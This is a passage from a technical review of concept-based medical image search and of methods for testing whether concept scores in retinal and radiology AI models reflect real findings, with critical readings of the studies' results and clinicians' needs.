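*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) tested a newer search without concept sliders. Four pathologists assessed 50 slides without help and then, a month later, with the five most similar slides from the archive. Their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% for grading liver cancer and from 85% to 91% for finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Every pathologist became more confident on both tasks, including one whose accuracy on the lymph nodes fell by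 one slide, from 92% to 88%. According to the paper, the search needs prospective validation before clinical use.

Tests of concept-based controls have been even smaller. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025) lets users guide a classifier when its prediction is uncertain, but only one medical student and one non-expert tried this. A trial to measure what SMILY's sliders contribute to diagnosis would have to give every pathologist the same search and archive, and turn on the sliders for only half of the cases.

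## Newer methods of searching medical images by concept

SMILY only has sliders for concepts that pathologists listed and labelled in images, and every search must start from a query image. Later methods remove one or the other of these limits. Some get their concepts from the image archive or from the radiology reports stored with it, and others let the user describe or draw the finding.

### Features found without labels

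A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features out of many, none of them chosen in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The embeddings came from two existing networks: BiomedParse, which learned from biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose network.

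For an embedding *h*, the autoencoder calculates

*z* = *S*(*Wh*) and *ĥ* = *Vz*

Here *W* and *V* are tables of weights, and *S* sets all but the largest values to 0. Training adjusts the weights so that *ĥ* is as close as possible to *h*. In the version chosen for BiomedParse, about 160 of 8,192 features are active for an average image. Because so few are active for each image, a feature is most useful if it corresponds to something that recurs across many images, such as the liver or the direction of the scan.

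Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the features mean anything. With embeddings from an untrained network, the autoencoder still explained up to 91.5% of the variation, close to the best result for BiomedParse (94.1%). But the features from the untrained network were of little use for recognising anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the full BiomedParse embedding.

The program keeps only the few strongest features of each image, which Wesp and colleagues call its fingerprint, and searches by comparing fingerprints using cosine similarity. Suppose the query has "axial CT" at 4 and "liver" at 3. An image with "axial CT" at 3 and "liver" at 4 has a similarity of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An image with "axial CT" at 4 and "lung" at 3 shares only one feature with the query, so its similarity is (4 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.64. The user can see that the second image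 ranked lower because it has "lung" instead of "liver", which the distance between two ordinary embeddings would not show.

The researchers ran this search for 1,000 test images and measured how close the first five results were to the query in the original embedding. With five features per fingerprint, the average similarity for BiomedParse was 0.954, compared with 0.976 for a search with the whole embedding, so the fingerprint retained 97.7% of the retrieval quality. For DINOv3, it retained 92.8%.

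These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two random images are, which the paper doesn't report. A BiomedParse fingerprint with a single feature reached 0.93, so most of the images may have similar embeddings. If random pairs averaged 0.90, the whole embedding would score 0.076 above chance and the five-feature fingerprint 0.054 above, or 71% as much. The measure also treats the original embedding as the standard, so it can't show whether a radiologist would find the results useful.

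### Naming the features and searching by text

The features start without names, so Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma 27B, a medical vision-language model, describe the 100 DINOv3 features and 100 BiomedParse features that responded most consistently to particular anatomy. For each feature, MedGemma received five images that strongly activated it, along with details such as the scan type and the patient's demographics. In a separate run, MedGemma received the images again and ranked five descriptions. It ranked the correct one first for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing.

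The test was fairly easy. The four wrong descriptions belonged to randomly chosen features, so the correct description might be of the liver and the wrong ones of the knee or skull. The 100 features were also the most consistent of several thousand. A name that suits the images that activate a feature most strongly may not accurately describe what the feature computes.

For a text search, a language model picks the features whose names match the query and builds a fingerprint from their average values. The researchers tried one query for axial CT of the abdomen and the area behind it in an elderly patient. With DINOv3, the search returned abdominal CT slices. BiomedParse had no feature specific to abdominal CT, so the language model chose features that mixed CT and MRI, and the search returned chest images. Wesp and colleagues list demographic constraints such as age among the unsolved problems.

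The dataset excludes diseased cases, so the experiment couldn't test a search for a tumour or a haemorrhage. Earlier work found clinically relevant features in chest x-rays, but used them to generate reports. In principle, a clinician could delete "liver" from a fingerprint or raise its value, much like moving a slider. Wesp and colleagues didn't test this, and no clinicians evaluated the search.

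### A separate representation for each finding

*RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of concepts, as SMILY did, but uses radiology reports instead of labelled images. Two radiologists listed 19 concepts for chest x-rays, including pleural effusion, fractures and pacemakers. A language model then extracted the passages about each concept from the reports of 203,602 examinations.

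Instead of a single embedding, RadPRISM calculates 19 lists of numbers, one for each item, and learns which parts of the x-ray to use for each. Training moves the list for pleural effusion towards an embedding of the patient's own passage about pleural effusion, and away from other patients' passages about it. The overall loss is the average over the items:

*L* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*₁₉) / 19

If a report has no passage about an item, that item doesn't contribute to the loss for that x-ray. The separate lists made the model better at recognising the findings. Its average AUC was 0.868, compared with 0.717 for a model that matched whole images to whole reports from the same data.

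Each search covers one item, such as chest drains. The program compares the x-ray's chest drain list with stored passages about chest drains and returns the closest passages, not images. For one patient with a drain on the right, the first result described a right-sided drain with its tip towards the top of the lung, as the patient's own report did. A present/absent label would have left out the side and position. Drexel and colleagues didn't test searching for similar images, which would require comparing the lists of two x-rays.

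Six radiology residents checked the output for 200 x-rays. On average across the 19 items, at least one of the first three passages was correct in 78% of cases. The rate was lowest for the two catch-all items, other devices and other bone findings (64% each), and for fractures (66%).

The 78% probably overstates how well the search would work for abnormal findings. A passage such as "no evidence of a fracture" is correct for a patient without a fracture, and most patients in the sample probably didn't have any given rare finding. Only one resident assessed each case, while able to see the model's output, and the residents didn't rate another search method for comparison.

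Giving each finding its own list also doesn't guarantee that the list represents only that finding. On x-rays from another hospital, RadPRISM detected pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) with an AUC of 0.973. But the point it weighted most lay inside the experts' outline in only 10% of cases. Drexel and colleagues suspect that the model relied on context, such as a chest tube. If so, a search for pneumothorax could match x-rays partly on whether they show a chest tube.

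### Adding conditions in words

A text query can ask for one finding and exclude another, which is like moving one slider up and another down. In *CXR-Retrieve*, Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) tested such queries on 5,159 chest x-rays and counted a result as correct only if it met every condition. They compared CXR-CLIP, an existing model that matches x-rays to reports, with a version they trained further on short captions. This training moved the model's representation of each x-ray closer to captions that agreed with the x-ray's labels and further from captions that contradicted them. The table shows the share of the first five results that were correct.

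| Query | CXR-CLIP | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| One finding | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| "A and B" | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| "A and no B" | 20.0% | 42.0% |

Erez and colleagues conclude that the new model behaves as if it has learned negation, but their figures suggest that much of the gain came from finding A more reliably when the query also said "and no B". If CXR-CLIP ignored the word "no", it should often return x-rays with both findings, yet only 2.7% of its results had both. About 77% had no confirmed finding A, even though the same model found A half the time when the query mentioned only A. Adding "and no B" therefore seems to have disrupted the search for A. The further training reduced the share of results without a confirmed A to about 56%.

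The labels also make exclusion easier than it would be in practice. Software extracted them from the reports, and 81% are blank because the report doesn't mention the finding. In the main results, a blank counts as "no B".

*RadIR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the user combine a query image with the name of an anatomical structure, so a radiologist can ask for CT scans with a similar pancreas. Naming the structure serves the same purpose as cropping the image in SMILY. For the pancreas, 61.5% of searches succeeded within the first five results, compared with 38.5% for a model that could only compare whole scans. For bones, the difference was much smaller (60.5% against 56.3%). *Anatomy-Aware Conditional Image-Text Retrieval* (2025) proposes a similar control. Neither kind of query lets the radiologist ask for a pancreas with a larger mass.

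In composed retrieval, the closest text equivalent of a slider, the user supplies an image and a short instruction about how the result should differ. *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval* (2025) tests this on tissue images with 488 queries. GPT-5 wrote the instructions from existing descriptions of the images, so they may not reflect what a pathologist would ask for. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a tool for medical education, the user names one element to remove and another to add.

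### Drawing the finding

A clinician may be able to picture a tumour without having an image of one to search with. Before the recent text-based methods, Kobayashi, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Sketch-based Medical Image Retrieval*, addressed this by letting the user draw it. The user picks a template slice of a brain or chest and sketches the tumour on it. One network turns the template into a code for normal anatomy, *n*, and another turns the sketch into a code for the abnormality, *a*. The query is their sum:

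*q* = *n* + *a*

SMILY also adds a shift to a starting point, but the direction of its shift is fixed in advance for each concept. With a sketch, the user changes the shift by drawing a different size, shape or position. For brain tumours, the user can also draw three kinds of tissue: tumour that takes up contrast dye, surrounding swelling, and a core that is dead or doesn't take up the dye.

Ten professionals tried the search on brain scans, and nine of them also tried it on lung scans. In one test, they searched from only a written description. Depending on the description, an average of 48% to 86% of the first five brain results were clinically similar, meaning they matched in size, location and contrast pattern. For lung cancer, the range was 24% to 84%, with the lowest figure for a tumour near the root of the lung. The lung version had only one label for tumour tissue, so users couldn't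 specify whether a tumour was solid or hazy.

All ten testers co-authored the paper and judged the results of their own searches. The tests show that people who know the project can use the tool, but independent clinicians might do less well or judge the results more strictly.

The methods differ in how much the user can adjust and in how much work a new concept requires:

| Method | What the user chooses | Can the user ask for more or less? | What a new concept requires |
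|---|---|---|---|
| SMILY's sliders | An image and a listed concept | Yes | About 20 labelled images |
| Sparse fingerprints | An image or a text query | Possible, but untested | A matching feature among those the network has learned |
| RadPRISM | An image and one of 19 items | No | Relevant report passages and retraining |
| CXR-Retrieve | Findings to include or exclude | Only present or absent | Labels and retraining |
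| RadIR | An image and a body part | No | Reports that mention the body part, and retraining |
| Sketch-based search | A template and a drawing | Yes, by changing the drawing | Outlines and retraining |

The newer methods mostly widen the choice of what to search for. Sketching is the only method in the table that has replaced the slider, in a test with users, as a way to ask for more of a finding.

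### Scoring results that are partly right

Most of these tests count each result as right or wrong, but a result can be partly relevant. Wei, Kurtz and Cloppet (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation*, give partial credit by comparing the medical concepts in the images' captions. They use a large medical vocabulary that links each term to broader and narrower ones, and measure the distance between two concepts as the number of links on the shortest path between them. "Veins" and "blood vessels" are one link apart, while "brain stem" and "head" are three apart.

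If *A* and *B* are the sets of concepts for the query and the result, the relevance is

relevance = (|*A* ∩ *B*| + λ|*R*|) / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The first term counts the concepts that the images share. *R* contains the unshared concepts that are one link away from a concept in the other set, and λ is 0.5, so each counts as half. If a query has "CT", "liver" and "veins", and a result has "CT", "liver" and "blood vessels", they share two of four concepts, which gives 0.5 without partial matches. "Veins" and "blood vessels" each add 0.5 to the count, raising the relevance to 3 / 4 = 0.75.

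The score also depends on the order of the results. The method divides the relevance of the result in position *j* by log₂(*j* + 1), adds these values up, and divides the total by the highest total any ranking could reach. If the two best images in the archive have relevances of 0.75 and 0.5, showing them in that order scores 1, while reversing them scores 0.91.

Partial credit made little difference in the experiments. When Wei and colleagues ranked images by the concepts in their captions, it raised the share of the first 30 results with the right organ and type of scan from 85.7% to 86.9%. Captions had only 3.4 concepts on average, so there were few opportunities for near matches. The organ and scan labels also came from those same concepts, so the test can't show whether the scores match a clinician's judgment of relevance.

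The distance between terms in a vocabulary would be a poor measure of how similar DR grades are. If mild, moderate and severe disease were separate terms under one broader term, every pair would be two links apart. A search for severe disease would get no credit for returning an image of moderate disease under the current limit of one link. With a limit of two links, an image of mild disease would get as much credit as one of moderate disease.

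Other researchers define relevance differently. RadIR counts a result as relevant if the similarity between the report sentences about the chosen body part exceeds 0.9. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) uses citations between case reports to find similar pairs. Because of these differences, RadIR's 61.5% and the 42.0% in *CXR-Retrieve* aren't comparable.

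### Searching retinal photographs

No published study appears to have tested a concept-controlled search of retinal images with clinicians. Existing retinal searches compare whole photographs. *Clinician-Friendly Foundation Models for Ophthalmic Image Diagnostics without Fine-Tuning or Technical Barriers* (2025) describes GlobeReady, which retrieved ten similar images for each of 168 fundus photographs covering 12 eye diseases. Assessors put its accuracy at 52% for the first result and 90% for the first ten. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy in Rare and Common Fundus Diseases* (2024) evaluates a similar search, RetiZero, by whether the retrieved images show the right disease.

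An ophthalmologist deciding between moderate and severe DR would benefit from seeing eyes that look much the same but have more haemorrhages, or have IRMA, rather than just other eyes with DR. FGADR already has enough labelled photographs for researchers to build sliders for IRMA and new vessels. A slider for the number of haemorrhages would probably need labels that record the count.

A sketch could specify the number of haemorrhages and the quadrants they occupy. Kobayashi and colleagues expect their method to work for any disease whose lesions can be outlined. But it performed worse on lung tumours than on the larger brain tumours, and many retinal lesions are only a few pixels wide.

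## Checking whether a concept score reflects what the model uses

When a grader shows "haemorrhages: 95%" beside a grade of severe, a doctor will probably assume that the score measures haemorrhages and that the grade depends on that score. Either can be true without the other. HierarchiRetina's grader received correct lesion outlines, but its grades did not depend on them. The prototype grader from Zhang and colleagues based its grades on "lesion" scores, but an artificial marker could change those scores.

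Researchers can check whether a score tracks the named finding by comparing it with expert labels, especially in eyes where the finding occurs without the others that usually accompany it. They have to change the score or the photograph and see whether the grade changes to find out if the grade depends on the finding.

### Lesions that occur together

Eyes with severe retinopathy usually have several kinds of lesion. A network learning to detect haemorrhages can therefore do well by estimating how diseased the retina looks overall. Its "haemorrhage" score will then be high for an eye with many exudates but no haemorrhages.

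Retinal networks seem to arrange images by overall severity. In *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models*, Fineschi, Panic and colleagues (2026) tested this for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, by running 3,931 pairs of photographs through RET-CLIP, a network trained on retinal photographs and clinical reports. The embeddings formed a gradual progression across the six severity scores instead of six clusters. The average embeddings for scores 0 and 1 were 0.005 apart in cosine distance, while those for scores 0 and 5 were 0.127 apart.

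Drusen (deposits under the retina) and pigment changes followed the same progression. CAVs for drusen and for pigment changes fitted to these embeddings would therefore probably both point largely towards more severe disease. However, some individual numbers in the embedding were associated with particular findings, so it may be possible to separate the findings.

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also represents a concept other than the one it is named after. They tested this with artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes, where they knew what defined each class. When colours and shapes combined freely, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the class of striped triangles. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high, although colour played no part in defining the class. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set,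 so the researchers think it probably didn't use red. Perfect recognition doesn't rule this out, because every red shape in those images was a triangle, and a network could use red as an extra clue without making mistakes.

Convincing TCAV scores can also come from CAVs that don't represent their concepts. Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs for clinical features in a skin cancer task, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random images as negatives, the CAVs classified only 50–65% of test images correctly. Using images labelled "absent" as negatives raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the CAV for regular vessels then resembled only the CAV for irregular vessels. Both seem to have detected whether any vessels were visible. Even so, irregular features had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful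 scores.

Storås and Sundgaard's case for TCAV rests on similar agreement with medical knowledge. A more direct check would compare eyes of the same grade. For example, if a score for hard exudates separated eyes with and without them with an AUC of 0.90 across all grades, but only 0.55 among eyes graded moderate, it would mostly be measuring severity. FGADR has enough labels to run this test on the common lesions.

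### When layers disagree

TCAV tests one layer of a network at a time, and the choice of layer can change the result. In the artificial images, CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. But judging by the TCAV scores, "cross" counted towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. The researchers suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

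They measure agreement between layers as

*S* = |2(*q* − 0.5)|

where *q* is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. If three of four layers are above it, *S* is 0.5. Full agreement gives 1 and an even split gives 0. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for everyday photographs, but 23% and 14% of the individual values were 0.5 or lower. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers. Storås and Sundgaard tested one, so it is unclear whether IRMA would still rank first at grade 2 in another.

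### Leakage through graded scores

A bottleneck model's haemorrhage score can leak a rough count of haemorrhages to the grading layer. Suppose two eyes have haemorrhages, but eye A scores 0.55 and eye B, which has more, scores 0.95. If the grading layer's weight for haemorrhages is 5 in the severe score and 0 in the moderate score, B's severe score is 5 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 2 points higher than A's. This multiplies the odds of severe over moderate by about 7.

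*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *y* is the grade, *c* is the yes/no concept, *ĉ* is the graded score and *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the grade, measured in bits. Suppose half of the eyes with haemorrhages are moderate and half are severe. Knowing only that haemorrhages are present leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If all the moderate eyes score 0.55 and all the severe ones 0.95, the score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit. If each score indicates the right grade only 80% of the time, 0.72 bits remain and the leakage is 0.28 bits.

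A score can also leak information about another concept. For example, the score for cotton wool spots might rise whenever an eye has haemorrhages.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates leakage with handwritten digits. The only concepts were "4" and "5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones in a dataset with no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always absent, so their true values were useless for the task, but graded scores still predicted the answer better than yes/no values did. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that graded scores preserve some of the structure of the original image, which the next layer can use.

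Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may remain whatever form the concepts take. For instance, a jointly trained model could learn to report haemorrhages only in severe eyes. Its yes/no answers would then reveal the grade, although comparing them with expert labels would expose the problem.

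Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that perform similarly but leak different amounts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more direct test. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the label, and another on the model's predictions of those concepts. If the classifier trained on the predictions performs better, the predictions contain extra information. The test then adds the other concepts one at a time and averages the gaps in performance between the two classifiers.

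A low leakage score doesn't show that a model relies on its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage as how much more information predicted concepts carried about the label than their true values did. In a single training run, a plain bottleneck model scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a design called ECBM only 0.002. ECBM scored low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

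How much a DR grader leaks is still unknown. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) validated its leakage measure on synthetic data and left real datasets to future work.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that an accurate model often needs leakage because concept lists are usually incomplete. For example, the six-lesion list cannot always separate moderate from severe retinopathy. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information the list lacks and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a penalty for wrong final predictions made after every concept is set to its true value.

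In a test on bird photographs with only 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga gave one model 500 extra unnamed outputs. With the penalty, it identified 73.3% of the birds, while a bottleneck model designed to leak little identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well, and the leaky one still improved when it received corrections. Without the penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

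The largest weights in the two models were also on mostly the same concepts. On average, 4.3 of the top five concepts for each species matched, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the low-leakage model. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a strong sign that both models use the concepts similarly. But 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of a prediction the named concepts explain. Most of the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy presumably come from the unnamed outputs.

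The paper accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but sets this aside as a general problem of neural networks. For a DR grader, what leaks matters a great deal. A rough count of haemorrhages should remain useful at another hospital, but traces of a particular camera could lead to wrong grades there. Measuring how much a score reveals about the grade does not distinguish these two kinds of leakage.

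### Reading a concept from the wrong part of the image

A concept score can be accurate on test images but depend on the wrong part of them. *RadPRISM*'s score for pneumothorax was probably one example. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) made heatmaps for individual concepts in bird photographs. The "wing" heatmap covered the whole bird, and the "leg color" heatmap did not mark the leg. The paper cautions that existing heatmap methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models, so the heatmaps could be partly at fault.

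Training labels can contribute to the problem. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that chest x-ray models trained with class-level concept labels used almost the same image features for every concept. If all x-rays in a class have the same concept labels, a model can predict them without learning each concept separately. Lesion labels derived from a DR grade carry a similar risk, and the prompts used to generate VLM-GCR's automatic labels included information about the grade.

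Nicolson and colleagues suggest mapping how much each position in an image contributes to a CAV. The outputs of a convolutional layer keep their position in the image, so a CAV has a group of numbers for each position. The length of that group, treated as a vector, measures the position's contribution. In the skin photographs, CAVs for clinical features drew mainly on the centre, where the lesion was, and the CAV for dark corners drew on the corners. A microaneurysm CAV that drew mainly on the rim of a fundus photograph would be suspect. An even map would be less informative, because microaneurysms can occur in many parts of the retina.

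### Blacking out parts of the retina

*ConceptSMILE* tests whether concept scores respond to the right parts of a retinal photograph. It divides each photograph into about seven regions, blacks out 50 combinations of them and records how the scores change. The experiment covered three concepts (lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc) in 40 photographs from four datasets. The scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

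If a score tracks its concept, it should change more when the black regions hide more of the relevant evidence. The table shows the lowest and highest average correlations between the change in score and the amount of evidence hidden, across the datasets and two ways of weighting the altered images.

| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41–0.66 | 0.18–0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13–0.51 | 0.57–0.71 |
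| Optic disc | 0.31–0.53 | 0.17–0.38 |

Qwen's vessel scores gave statistically significant correlations on all four datasets, but its lesion scores gave none. MedSAM's lesion scores did so on two.

Another test compared the regions that most affected each score with reference labels. For MedSAM's lesion score, the AUC was between 0.18 and 0.41 on every dataset, while guessing would give 0.5. *ConceptSMILE* attributes the weak lesion results to lesions being small, sparse and varied. Results consistently below chance suggest a more basic problem, either in the scores or in using seven large regions to locate tiny lesions.

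The researchers also added a date to each photograph. Qwen's lesion explanations hardly changed (an overlap of 0.98 to 1.00), while MedSAM's changed more (0.43 to 0.60). High stability is reassuring only if the score also responds to lesions, because a score that didn't depend on the photograph would be perfectly stable.

Masking can show that a score depends on a region if the black patch affects the model only by hiding evidence. But a large black patch makes the photograph look unlike a normal retina, which could itself change the score. The experiment treated all lesions as one concept, so it cannot show whether exudates change a haemorrhage score. It also did not test a DR grader, and the paper acknowledges that its results do not prove causation.

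### Painting over the lesions

Inpainting removes a lesion by filling the area with plausible background, which alters the image less than a black patch does. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, tried this with RETFound, a network pretrained on about 1.6 million retinal images. The network classified photographs from the FIVES dataset as healthy, DR or glaucoma.

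They first noticed that the visible circle of retina was usually slightly larger in photographs of healthy eyes. To remove this clue, they trimmed all the photographs to the same field of view. They then made several other changes, each to a fresh copy of the trimmed photographs.

| Photographs | RETFound's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.927 |
| Trimmed to the same field of view | 0.806 |
| Trimmed, with detected lesions painted over | 0.803 |
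| Trimmed, with background contrast reduced | 0.763 |
| Trimmed, with background brightness standardised | 0.760 |
| Trimmed, with background colour standardised | 0.725 |
| Trimmed, with all three background changes | 0.682 |

Painting over the lesions also barely changed the share of DR eyes that RETFound recognised, which went from 0.838 to 0.831. Li and colleagues warn against concluding from this that RETFound ignores lesions. The software that detected the lesions may have missed some, and the surrounding tissue may still have contained signs of disease. The inpainting also left the vessels, the areas next to them and the optic disc untouched, so any new vessels on the disc or haemorrhages beside a vessel would have remained.

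Accuracy can also miss large changes in the model's predicted probabilities. If the probability of DR fell from 0.95 to 0.60 in every diseased eye, RETFound would still classify all of them as DR. The change in probability for each photograph would be more informative, as would a comparison with the effect of painting over healthy patches of the same size.

The larger drops in accuracy show that RETFound is sensitive to the edge of the photograph and to the general appearance of the retina. Some of this sensitivity may be a harmful shortcut, but the background can also contain real signs of disease, so the test doesn't separate the two.

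Inpainting can test whether a classification depends on the removed lesions, if the removal is complete and leaves no traces. RETFound gives no concept scores, so this experiment could not check whether any were correctly named. In a bottleneck model, inpainting could test both the grade's dependence on the lesions and the naming of the scores. Painting over only the haemorrhages should lower the haemorrhage score, leave the exudate score about the same, and change the grade where the grading scale requires it.

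### Generating retinal images

A generative model could in principle produce two versions of a retina that differ only in one finding. Wakefield-Skórniewska and Papież (2026) tested a related technique in *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces*. They generated retinal images from a person's age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure status, and whether the person would have a heart attack, stroke or chronic lung disease within three years. The method generated new retinas and did not edit DR lesions in an existing photograph.

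The results show that such a test can mislead when the same network helps to make the images and judge them. The researchers used embeddings from four retinal networks, including RETFound, to guide image generation. When each network assessed images generated from its own embeddings, it predicted age and sex almost perfectly. A separate classifier trained on real photographs identified sex correctly in 72.5% of real images, but in only 58% to 64% of the generated ones. So in a test of concept scores, a person or a different model has to confirm that an edited image shows the intended finding.

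The generative model can also introduce unintended changes. The separate classifier explained 62% of the variation in age in real photographs, but only 40% after the model reconstructed them without any intended edits. A drop in a haemorrhage score after an edit might therefore come from the reconstruction. Researchers could account for this by comparing each edited photograph with an unedited reconstruction of the same photograph.

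If an edit changed only the haemorrhages, a change in the grade would be strong evidence that the grade depended on them. No current result shows that a generator can reliably make such an edit for DR. Lesions that occur together again make this difficult, because a generator trained on images of real eyes may add exudates along with haemorrhages, much as the fused-glands slider introduced other findings.

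### When a doctor can check the score

A concept score can be useful even if it fails some of these tests. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that experts' explanations are sometimes incomplete too, and sees little reason to prefer a less accurate model that explains no more. In DR, a high haemorrhage score can prompt a doctor to look for a bleed. If the bleed is visible, the doctor can use it to grade the eye, regardless of how the network produced the score.

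This works best for findings that a doctor can recognise quickly in the photograph, particularly if the system marks where they are, and less well for findings that are hard to recognise, such as IRMA. Low scores are harder to check than high ones, because confirming that an eye has no new vessels means searching the whole photograph, which is the work that automatic grading is meant to save.

Seeing the haemorrhages also confirms only that they exist. The grading model may have rated the eye as severe because of the image's colour or edge, and the doctor cannot tell this from the photograph. A doctor who checks only that haemorrhages are present may accept a wrong grade because the explanation beside it is true. Counting the haemorrhages in each quadrant allows the doctor to judge the grade independently.

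Even a correct explanation may not help if it doesn't fit the user's thinking. In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) studied sonographers who used a model to estimate the age of a pregnancy. Explanations that did not match the sonographers' own reasoning could reduce both their trust and their performance.

The argument for using imperfect scores depends on a doctor looking at the photograph. If a screening programme sends patients home on the grader's result alone, no doctor can catch a wrong score, so the programme needs evidence from tests like these before relying on the explanations.

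## What clinicians need and how explanations affect their decisions

A doctor can catch a wrong concept score only if they understand what the score refers to and have time to check it against the photograph. Researchers have often asked clinicians what they want from an explanation, but have less often measured how explanations affect their decisions.

Evidence from user studies of explainable AI in healthcare is thin. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues read in full 274 healthcare papers that had passed a screening meant to keep only user studies. Of these, 84 had no test with users, and another 18 had tested people without relevant knowledge, such as laypeople for a breast cancer task. Only 82 papers met all the review's criteria, which included a real AI model and an evaluation of the explanation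 itself.

### What clinicians ask for

In an early Google study, pathologists wanted to know more about a model than its reasons in a single case. For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used a model's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about the model's known strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had optimised it to do, and how it tended to classify borderline cases. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same need as understanding the AI's "medical personality".

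A list of lesions for one eye doesn't show a diabetic retinopathy (DR) grader's general limitations. An ophthalmologist using the grader would also want to know, for example, whether it has no concept for venous beading or often grades severe eyes as moderate.

Clinicians also want evidence that the model works at their own site. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, 25 respondents (53.2%) said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and 18 (38.3%) were uncertain. Some wanted documentation that the system performs at least as well as a radiologist and has been tested thoroughly on their own mammography equipment. One trusted AI on easy cases but less so when the breast tissue was harder to assess.

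For individual cases, clinicians want reasons they can check, stated in their own vocabulary. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* distinguishes methods that show which inputs influenced a prediction from explanations that translate those signals into recognisable findings. It adds that an explanation's value depends on who receives it and what decision it is for.

Zhu and colleagues encountered this need while developing AICare, a tool that predicts risks from patients' health records. In early interviews, clinicians rejected a bare risk score because it didn't show how the disease had progressed. They wanted to compare the reasons for a score with the patient's history. Clinicians who later used the tool also wanted it to suggest follow-up tests and link surprising findings to guidelines. A DR grading model could similarly show the text of the 4-2-1 rule next to a prediction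 of IRMA.

These wishes can conflict with saving time, because the details that help most in checking a grade, such as haemorrhage counts, are slow to verify.

### A second opinion or an automatic decision

A specialist who uses a model as a second opinion can compare its explanation with the image, but no one makes that comparison in a screening programme that acts on the model's grade alone. Screening clinics can also have different needs from specialists. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues report Google's field study of DR screening at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs and a model graded them. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs from the first six months because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no properly darkened room,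 and slow internet connections delayed the results. Zhu and colleagues likewise list poor lighting, slow connections and hardship for patients among the reasons accurate systems fail in clinics.

A nurse with a rejected photograph needed to know what was wrong with the picture and whether another attempt was likely to work, so an explanation based on lesions wouldn't have helped.

Lesion concepts could still help other people in an automatic programme. An ophthalmologist who receives a referral could start from the lesions the model reported, and an auditor could use them to look for patterns in its mistakes. Both uses would come too late to help a patient whom the model wrongly sends home, so the programme also needs regular checks of a sample of its negative results.

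### What gastroenterologists thought of concept explanations

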